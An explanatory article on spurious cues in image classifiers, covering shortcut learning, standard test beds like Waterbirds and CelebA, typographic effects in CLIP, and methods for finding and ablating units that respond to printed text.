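# Spurious correlations in image classifiers and the removal of individual units

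## Spurious cues, units and what it means to remove a unit

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list, such as "apple" or "cow". Instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers show a neural network many correctly labelled pictures and adjust the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The rule the network learns can be poor even when its answers are good. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. When they put a paper label with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as "iPod".

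A neural network consists of many small components called units, and in some networks a fair number of them respond to letters and words. An engineer might try to stop a model from using a cue like this by finding and deleting the units that respond to it. Whether that works depends on what "respond", "delete" and "use" mean, so this section defines those terms first.

### Cues, core features and shortcuts

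The word on the apple is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the object what it is. The apple's shape, skin and stalk are core features, which belong to the object and still predict the label when the setting changes. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) makes much the same distinction. In one of its examples, photographs of sticking plasters often show fingers, which are not part of the plaster.

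Singla and Feizi relied on crowd workers to decide which cues were spurious. Five workers looked at each visual pattern that a network had learned and judged whether it lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. The majority answer was used. This method suits cues that have a location in the image. Singla and Feizi concede that it may not work for something like a person's gender, which a heatmap cannot outline.

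A shortcut is a decision rule, learned in training, that uses a spurious cue and fails where the correlation no longer holds. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three pass a test on new pictures of the same kind, so such a test can't show which rule the network learned. When the test pictures broke the link between shape and location, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by location.

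A cue can therefore correlate with the label without a model relying on it. Location predicted the label in those pictures whatever network was trained on them, but a network relies on location only if its output changes with location. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, the classic type for images, could not have taken this particular shortcut because of its design. Counting how many cows in the training images stand on grass shows only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a model takes it, one has to change the cue and see whether the output changes.

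Singla and Feizi added noise to either the spurious or the core regions of an image and measured how far accuracy fell. A standard network recognised the class "drake", a male duck, largely by the spurious regions. Noise over any of these lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise over any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small patches of weights, often three wide and three high. The network slides each filter over the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers underneath by the weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative result with zero. This produces a new grid, with high values where the image matches the filter's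 pattern. The new grid is called a channel, or feature map, and its values are the channel's activations.

The filters in each layer take all the channels of the previous layer as input, so complex patterns build up from simple ones. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe the usual progression from units in low layers that detect textures or shapes to units in high layers that detect things like dog heads and bicycle wheels. A "unit" here is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. A text unit is one that responds to letters or words in the image.

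After the last convolutional layer, a typical network averages each channel over all its positions, which leaves one number per unit. A final linear layer turns these numbers into a score for every class *c*:

score(*c*) = w(*c*,1) · a₁ + w(*c*,2) · a₂ + … + w(*c*,n) · aₙ + b(*c*)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, w(*c*,*i*) is the learned weight between that unit and class *c*, and b(*c*) is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, n is 2,048. A text unit in the last layer can raise the score for "truck" directly. A text unit in an earlier layer can raise it only through later units, possibly by a great many routes.

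The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much each unit contributes to a class score. Singla and Feizi multiplied each last-layer unit's average activation by its weight and kept the units with the five largest products for each class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends their crowd study to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Of 5,000 pairs of class and unit, the workers judged 630, about one in eight, to be spurious. For 15 classes, all five leading units were spurious. The network had been trained to resist tiny input changes designed to cause errors, which tends to make units easier to interpret, so the count may not hold for ordinary networks.

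### Removing a unit

Ablation means setting the output of a component to zero or to a constant, and observing what changes. For a unit with activation aᵢ(x) on the image x, the two common versions are:

- zero ablation: aᵢ(x) → 0
- mean ablation: aᵢ(x) → āᵢ, the average of aᵢ over a set of images

The replacement value is the same for every image, so the unit no longer carries any information about the image. The rest of the network is unchanged. For a convolutional unit, the replacement covers the entire channel, as in Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. "Deletion" and "pruning" are other words for the same operation, used mostly when the engineer means to keep the edit. The effect of the ablation is the model's performance with the unit ablated minus its performance when intact.

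Researchers can remove a unit by setting its activation to zero or to its mean. Morcos and colleagues used zero because they found that the mean did more damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy drops from both methods in seven language models. The correlation between the two sets of drops was at least 0.988 in five models whose average activations lay close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero. This suggests that the choice matters when average activations are not close to zero. In an image network that replaces negative values with zero, any unit that is ever active has an average above zero, so the two methods may well give different results.

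Ablating a unit removes information that later layers needed, but it also feeds those layers a replacement value that can distort what they compute. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second effect "spoofing". To estimate its size, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm, using a small version of GPT-2 and a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the harm under the best constant was only 11.1% of the harm under zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm under mean ablation. Most of the harm measured under zero ablation therefore came from the zero itself rather than the missing information. These percentages come from one language task, but in general a fall in accuracy after a deletion is not a clean measure of how much the model needed the unit.

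Ablating a unit can show how it affects the output. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, and then deleted a single unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23%, and on bedrooms by 15%. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, they deleted a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background, and the classes most affected were ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle, objects that tend to carry lettering. Anyone who deletes text units should expect some similar loss of accuracy and check for it class by class.

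Removing units can also raise accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports gains on some classes after ablations that harmed the network overall, and Zhou and colleagues saw slight gains on classes with no evident connection to the deleted unit. So a gain after deleting text units does not by itself prove that the text was the reason. One also needs to delete a comparable set of other units and check whether accuracy rises in the same way.

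An ablation cannot show that the unit represents only one thing. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an old video game console, removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. They implement simple functions such as addition, and one game happened to need a function that the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Similarly, a unit whose deletion makes a classifier less sensitive to printed words may also serve other functions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) documents a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Here, a mixed unit is one whose activation depends on both a spurious cue and core features, so deleting it removes its response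 to both.

The absence of an effect is no more conclusive. If two units carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing.

### Measuring what the cue costs

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on test images without the added cue. In a conflict test set, which some papers call an adversarial test set, the cue points to a wrong class or appears at random. Clean accuracy minus accuracy on the conflict set is the accuracy the model loses because of the cue.

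Take an invented classifier that gets 80% of clean images right and 60% of conflict images. The cue costs it 20 percentage points. An engineer deletes some units, and accuracy on the conflict images rises to 65%. Then:

share of the gap closed = (edited − original) / (reference − original) = (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 25%

All three quantities are accuracies. "Original" and "edited" refer to the conflict test set before and after the deletion, and "reference" is the clean accuracy of the unedited model. Using accuracies consistently matters because the same result can sound quite different in another form. The error rate here fell from 40% to 35%, a reduction of one eighth, but that figure doesn't show how much of the damage came from the cue. The share of the gap closed doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy caused by the edit. If the deletion had also lowered clean accuracy to 70%, the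 share would still be 25%, so clean accuracy after the edit has to be reported with it.

Some cues can't be removed from a photograph, so there is no version without the cue to test. In such cases, researchers can use worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images sorted by class and cue. Two classes and two values of the cue make four groups.

### The standard test beds

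In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious cue. Blond men account for 1,387 of its 162,770 training images.

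With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, the latter below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which images are in the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a training method, PDE, that did slightly better than competing methods on the original data, but whose score dropped by about 34.7% when the minority group's composition changed. A good score on the standard split can therefore overstate a model's robustness.

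In the third kind of test bed, the experimenter adds the cue. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, whose deletion experiment is described later, uses photographs from ten ImageNet classes. It prints the correct class name in the corner of half the training images and a random class name on every test image. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) blends a handwritten digit that matches the class into the corner of small photographs, and also uses Waterbirds and CelebA. Added cues are artificial, but they have a large advantage for testing deletion because the experimenter can show a model the same photograph with the right word, a wrong word or no word, which is impossible with the gender of a face in CelebA.

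## How classifiers come to rely on printed text and other cues

A network can learn to read the words in its training pictures even though no engineer programs it to. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a number called the loss, and reading a word can lower the loss just as recognising an object can.

### Why training rewards any predictive cue

For a single image, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With ten classes, a network that only guesses gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. If half the pictures in each class have the class name printed on them, the network could learn to read the names and nothing else. On those pictures, p might rise to 0.99 and the loss fall to 0.01, while on the other half the network would still guess. The average loss would then be about 1.16. A network that recognised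 half the objects by shape, with the same confidence, and guessed the rest would have the same average loss, so the loss does not favour either solution.

The same indifference shows in how the weights change. Take the class-score formula from the previous section and convert the scores to probabilities in the standard way. One training step on an image of class *c* then changes the weight between unit *i* and that class as follows:

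change in w(*c*,*i*) = η · (1 − p) · aᵢ

Here η is a small constant that sets the step size. The weight grows whenever the unit is active on an image that the network does not yet classify with confidence, whether the unit is active because of a truck's wheels or the word "truck". A similar correction passes back to the earlier layers and adjusts their filters, so the network can acquire text units that it did not have at the start.

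Once the network recognizes the word, p on the lettered trucks is about 0.99, and the factor (1 − p) has dropped from 0.9 to 0.01. From then on, those pictures hardly change any weights, including those of units that respond to wheels. Only the unlettered trucks still train the network to recognize what a truck looks like. If every truck in the training set had the word printed on it, the network would learn almost nothing more about the appearance of trucks after that point.

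Some of this reliance is statistically justified. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) that when a cue and a core feature are correlated, even the best possible classifier for the training data relies on the cue to some degree. Minimising error therefore explains why networks use cues, but not why they often use them far more than the data justify.

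### Why easy cues tend to win

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple decision rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between classes needs when a classifier uses only that feature. The simplest features need only one piece.

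Shah and colleagues then made pictures by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. A zero always went with a car and a one always went with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test pictures did not change the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. Yet the photographs were usable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

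Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is the worse predictor, whereas the digit was the slightly better one. In a further experiment with artificial data, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%. Training had therefore missed a better solution that the networks had the capacity and data to learn. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem either, because they all relied on the simplest feature.

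These datasets are deliberately extreme, and real images rarely offer such a clear choice between cues. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the stacked-picture test with ten digits and ten classes of photograph, and finds that the network relies mainly on the digits. Ordinary classifiers are probably closer to this than to relying on one cue alone.

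Hermann and colleagues distinguish predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Discussions of shortcuts often conflate the two. They generated data with one core feature and one shortcut feature and varied both properties. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was never more reliable than that, but its signal in the input could be made up to 64 times as strong. They measured bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, so a network that scores zero may still rely on the shortcut, but only as much as the optimal classifier does.

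When a shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks used it over a more reliable cue. This bias toward the shortcut grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of it, but adding one hidden layer with a standard nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks. Write *a* for a feature's availability and μ for the distance between its average value in a class and the class boundary, which grows with predictivity. A network that replaces negative values with zero is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

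a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Greater availability can thus make up for lower predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ of about 1.28, compared with about 0.25 for one that is right 60% of the time. By this rule, a classifier relies more on the less predictive feature once it is about five times as available. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth-order derivative, so the rule indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

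A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on a less predictive shape than on a more predictive one when the less predictive shape covered more of the picture. On images from Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. As they did so, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

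Availability and predictivity may be harder to separate outside controlled experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability differently, from the trained network, and finds that a shortcut's availability rises with its correlation with the label.

A printed class name usually covers a small part of the picture, which should make it less available to a classifier. When the typeface and corner are fixed, though, the name is nearly the same pattern of pixels every time, so a few filters can detect it, whereas trucks come in many shapes, colours and angles. The experiments above did not test printed words, but this uniformity plausibly makes up for the small size. A word that appears in many typefaces and positions is harder to learn, so it has to help more with classification for a network to learn it.

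### A tag on horse photographs

An ordinary classifier comes to rely on printed text when some piece of text happens to accompany a class in the data. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the facial expressions of the people who questioned it (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

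Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of the image and draws a linear boundary between the summaries. The two had nearly the same average precision on horses, 81.6% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

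To see what each classifier used, the researchers traced the class score back to the pixels and drew a heatmap of their contributions. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. This classifier missed the horse when the researchers edited out the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it. Nobody had noticed the problem in the years the benchmark had been in use.

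The deep network ignored the tag, although people often retell this story as one about neural networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses. But the network had learned to use the borders of aeroplane photographs. The researchers had made photographs square by filling the borders with repeated edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. The network's output changed when they filled the borders in another way.

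The Fisher vector classifier learned the tag as a visual pattern, without reading the letters as text. A logo or a smudge in the same corner would have worked as well. Similarly, a classifier trained on pictures with printed class names only needs to tell about ten letter patterns apart, and its training doesn't require it to learn what any other word looks like.

### Why CLIP learns to read

CLIP's training rewards a general ability to read text in images. The model learns to match images from the internet with their captions. If a photograph shows a shop front and the caption names the shop, reading the sign identifies the right caption. The same holds for book covers, banners and product labels. Goh and colleagues argue more broadly that captioning internet pictures takes cultural knowledge, such as which sport a stadium hosts or who is giving a speech.

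They found effects of this pressure in single units. One unit in a late layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". They saw similar units in an earlier version of the model that had learned by predicting the text of captions instead of matching captions to images, which suggests that the captions matter more than the training method.

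OpenAI describes a "finance" unit in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so an attacker can make the model answer "piggy bank" by putting dollar signs on a picture of a dog. In a harsher test, Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI considers this vulnerability peculiar to CLIP and attributes it to training on images and text together. OpenAI is right insofar as the vulnerability depends on what words mean. An attacker can steer CLIP towards almost any class by writing its name, whereas the tag on the horse photographs could mislead a classifier towards only one class.

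The two origins also require different repairs. In an ordinary classifier, text units that arose by accident may have little other use. In CLIP, a unit like the Spider-Man one is mixed, so deleting it may do more harm. This may be one reason to intervene elsewhere in the model, as *Dyslexify* does by ablating attention heads that carry typographic information.

### How few examples are enough

A fifth of the horse photographs is a large share. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how small the share of images with a cue could be for a network still to learn it. They used two collections of 60,000 training images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and a third of 50,000 small colour photographs. In each, they chose a target class and added one of seven fixed patterns to some of its images: three small marks, three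 patterns of random noise at different strengths, and one that resembled the core feature of another digit. The number of altered images started at zero and rose through 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 100 to a maximum of several thousand for the digits and clothing and 1,000 for the colour photographs.

Their spurious score is the share of test images on which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 1/n, where n is the number of classes. With ten classes, the threshold is 10 percentage points.

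With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered images than with none, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. Noise spread over the whole image was generally easier to learn than a small mark, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about area. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

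A network can pick up a cue from one to three training examples, but it takes somewhat more before the cue noticeably lowers accuracy. A rise of 10 percentage points in a probability need not change the predicted label. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images, clear additional losses in accuracy began at around 10 to 100 altered training images, which is still at most about 0.2% of the data.

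Artificial noise may be unusually easy to learn, so they also tried natural settings, such as autumn scenery or water. They removed every training photograph that showed one setting, then put back a few that showed it with a single class. Ten such pictures, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased wrong predictions of that class in five of nine trials and had no clear effect in the other four.

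Cleaning a dataset by hand is therefore unreliable, since an inspector would have to catch nearly every instance. Yang and colleagues found that penalising large weights or adding noise to the training images weakened the learned correlation but did not eliminate it. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples were not effective either.

### Cues in recent models

Larger datasets have not solved the problem. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied traces, invisible to people, that camera settings and JPEG compression leave in the pixels. These traces correlate with content because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

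To test whether such correlations cause classifiers to rely on them, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the share of images that received their class's combination. As that share rose, the trained ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression. At high shares, it also became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images compressed in the same class-specific way.

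In a similar experiment, CLIP-style models were trained on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, chosen to have strong, natural or weak correlations between camera settings and topic. The stronger the correlation, the more camera settings interfered with recognition.

The effect is modest under natural conditions. Researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet to classify test images by finding the most similar training images. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points depending on whether the training images with matching compression came from the right class or from wrong ones. For resizing, the difference was 4.2 points. Blurring, recolouring and greying some of the training images cut these differences to 1.4 and 1.8 points, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point.

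The effects are larger for visible cues in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such cues. For each object, GPT-4 proposes things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each proposed cue. For the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking, the model under test answers three wordings of the question whether the object is in the picture. Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest effect for each object.

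These are the average percentages of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Every model missed the object more often when the cue was absent, and reported an absent object several times as often when only the cue was present. Warning the models about a specific cue did not help much. For Llama-3.2, on a set of images chosen for their strong cues, naming the most harmful cue narrowed the gap in recognition from 10.4 points to 9.6.

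Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers directly on the output of a vision encoder, the component that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. The gap was about 6 points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model. Much of the reliance therefore seems to arise before any language processing, where rewording the question would not affect it.

The gaps in the table probably overstate the effect of the cue alone. They are for the worst cue for each object, and they come from comparing different photographs with and without that cue. A hydrant photographed in a warehouse, for example, may also be smaller or partly hidden. All five models are fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the largest current systems, but the newest, a 9-billion-parameter model from February 2026, shows the same pattern as the others.

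### When a cue is fair evidence

Some spurious cues are useful, so engineers should not remove every one they find. A label on a bottle is good evidence of what is inside, and people rely on labels all the time. The word is spurious by a strict definition, because it does not make the object a bottle of cola, but a classifier that ignored it would be worse at telling cola from iced tea. The trade-sign unit that Zhou and colleagues deleted was partly detecting useful evidence of this kind, and deleting it made the classifier worse at recognizing ambulances and pop bottles.

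Researchers differ on what makes a cue spurious. Hosseini and colleagues exclude parts of the object itself, so a road counts as a spurious cue for a hydrant, but a screen can't be one for a laptop. Lapuschkin and colleagues ask whether a classifier's strategy would still work outside the benchmark. Their Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, which works for most boats, but it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. For Stojnić and colleagues, the harm depends on whether the correlation is stable. They also found that the sensitivity they had studied can be useful, since the networks most sensitive to compression were better at detecting AI-generated images.

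Stability seems the most useful of these tests for deciding whether to delete a unit, because it concerns the conditions in which the model will be used. It also shows the limit of the statistical argument that some reliance is optimal, since Hermann and colleagues compute the optimum for the training data. If printed words are reliable in that data but misleading in use, the best amount of reliance in use is lower and may be zero.

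A rough calculation makes the choice concrete. Suppose that deleting text units costs 2 percentage points of accuracy on images with truthful text or none, and gains 30 points on images with misleading text. If *q* is the share of misleading images in use, the deletion raises overall accuracy when

30*q* > 2(1 − *q*)

that is, when *q* exceeds about 6%. In an ordinary photo library, misleading text is likely to be much rarer than that, and the deletion would do more harm than good. In a filter for banned products, the sellers choose what to write on their pictures, and they need nothing more than pen and paper. There the past frequency of misleading text is a poor guide, because sellers will use it more once they learn that it works.

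## How the units that respond to a cue are found

To delete the units that respond to text, an engineer first has to find them. The last layer of a ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 units, and none of them are labeled. The engineer can check which images activate a unit, or measure how much the class scores depend on it. Deleting a unit can reduce reliance on a cue only if the unit both responds to the cue and affects the prediction, and most search methods test for only one of these.

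### Matching units to marked regions

Probably the first automatic method compares the places where a unit is active with the places where a concept appears. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with labels for more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exact pixels. The researchers ran every image through a network and found, for each unit, the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The positions above that threshold, enlarged to the size of the image, form the unit's mask M. If L is the region marked with a concept, the overlap score is

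IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images. IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit's masks cover 400 pixels, printed words cover 300 and the two share 100, the union is 600 pixels and the score is 17%. Each unit gets the label with the highest score, and Bau and colleagues counted it as a detector if the score was above 4%.

That threshold is low, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the most interpretable design tested, only a small fraction of units meet it. Part of the reason is that the masks cover 0.5% of positions by construction, so a unit can't score much above 5% for a concept that fills 10% of all pixels. A unit with a low score can still be a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues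 (2020) found a unit whose overlap with aeroplanes was only 9.0%, but a simple cut-off on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Human raters checked the labels from *Network Dissection* against 15 highly activating images per unit. They accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by people. These percentages cover only units that people could interpret.

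The method's main weakness for spurious cues is that it can only find concepts that someone has marked. An engineer who doesn't suspect a watermark won't have marked any. This matters much less when the cue is already known. For example, an experimenter who printed class names on the images knows exactly which pixels they cover.

### Describing a unit in words

MILAN, the labelling method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generates a short description of each unit instead of choosing from a fixed list. Its input is the 15 images that activate the unit most, each masked to highlight the regions where the activation is above the unit's 99th percentile. To learn how people describe these sets of images, the researchers showed crowd workers the sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks and collected three descriptions of each.

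They then trained two models on these descriptions. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set E with the words d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that fit almost any unit. Suppose p(d | E) is 0.012 for "objects" and 0.010 for "printed words", but people call 5% of units "objects" and only 0.1% "printed words". With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −3.8 and "printed words" scores −3.2, so MILAN picks "printed words". The researchers kept λ small because the full penalty also discourages common words like "the" and produces clumsy phrases.

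One can then search the descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter" to get a list of text units. The deletion experiment in the next section uses this method. Errors in MILAN's descriptions carry over to the list. MILAN overlooked the cupcakes in the unit for dog faces and cupcakes. It labeled a unit "noodle dishes" that a person described as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. It labeled a unit for sea life "similar color patterns". For a unit active on a crowd, it wrote "athletes", which describes the context instead of the highlighted region.

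This last kind of error is the most worrying for spurious cues, because a cue and its object appear in the same picture. If MILAN labelled a unit "trucks" when the unit was active on the printed word "truck", a keyword search would miss it. The search can also return units that respond to more than the cue. MILAN labelled one unit "red colored object with text", and a person described it in nearly the same way, so it probably responds to red objects as well as text.

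It is hard to say how accurate the descriptions are overall. On networks left out of its training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against human descriptions on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for *Network Dissection*. But the human descriptions scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against one another. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that labelling every unit "depictions" scores better on these data than any real labelling method. The benchmark therefore rewards vague labels, and a good score is weak evidence that a label is right.

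Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, needs no training on human descriptions. An image captioner describes the images that activate the unit most, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the method picks a label largely by how strongly its pictures activate the unit. On a scale of 1 to 5, raters gave these labels an average of 4.15 for a ResNet-50, compared with 3.21 for labels from MILAN and 3.14 for those from *Network Dissection*.

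### Checking a label beyond the top images

Those raters saw only the ten images that activated each unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that this test is flawed because it ignores weaker activations and doesn't check whether every image that fits the label activates the unit. This matters for deletion because the label "words" would pass the test for a unit whose strongest images all show printed words, even if the unit also responds at half strength to wheels in thousands of others.

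Oikarinen and colleagues measure the correlation, across all images, between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept named by its label. Having people annotate every image would cost about $600 to check one label for one unit, so they show raters mostly the images likely to affect the estimate. This sampling and a better way of combining noisy ratings cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The best labels in their comparison came from Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, a format that seems to suit units that respond to several concepts.

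The concept named for a unit can also be checked with generated or edited images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) generates images of the concept and compares the unit's response to them with its response to images of other concepts. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove the named object from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene, then checks whether the unit's activation falls.

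With printed words, an engineer can do this without a generator and without labels. It is enough to run the same photographs with and without the word and record the average change in each unit:

response(*i*) = average of [aᵢ(photo with word) − aᵢ(photo without word)]

Units that detect only edges or contrast will also respond to the cue, so the comparison should include a meaningless pattern of the same size and colour. The comparison is a good way to find units that respond to a known cue, but like the labels, it doesn't show whether the classifier uses them.

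### Starting from the class score

Singla and Feizi started from the last layer of the network, which has 2,048 units. For each class, they ranked these units by average activation times weight and kept the top five, few enough for people to inspect. For each unit, they showed workers the five images of the class that activated it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and copies of the images altered to activate the unit more strongly. The altered copies helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

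The first study covered five units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, or 1,160 pairs of class and unit. Workers judged 160 of the pairs spurious and 1,000 core. They found at least one spurious unit in 93 classes, and judged all five units spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

Singla and Feizi checked whether judgements based on five images held for more images. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 images of the class that activated the unit most and showed workers the top five and bottom five. In 152 of 160 cases (95%), most workers said that both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing. Each check used images from only one class, so it doesn't show what else the unit responds to.

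The cut-off at five probably misses some cues, since workers found more spurious units at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. Averaging also lowers the rank of units that detect cues present in only some of the images. Suppose a unit detected only the copyright tag on the horse photographs. About a fifth of those photographs carried the tag, so the unit's average activation would be about a fifth of its value on tagged ones, perhaps too low for the top five.

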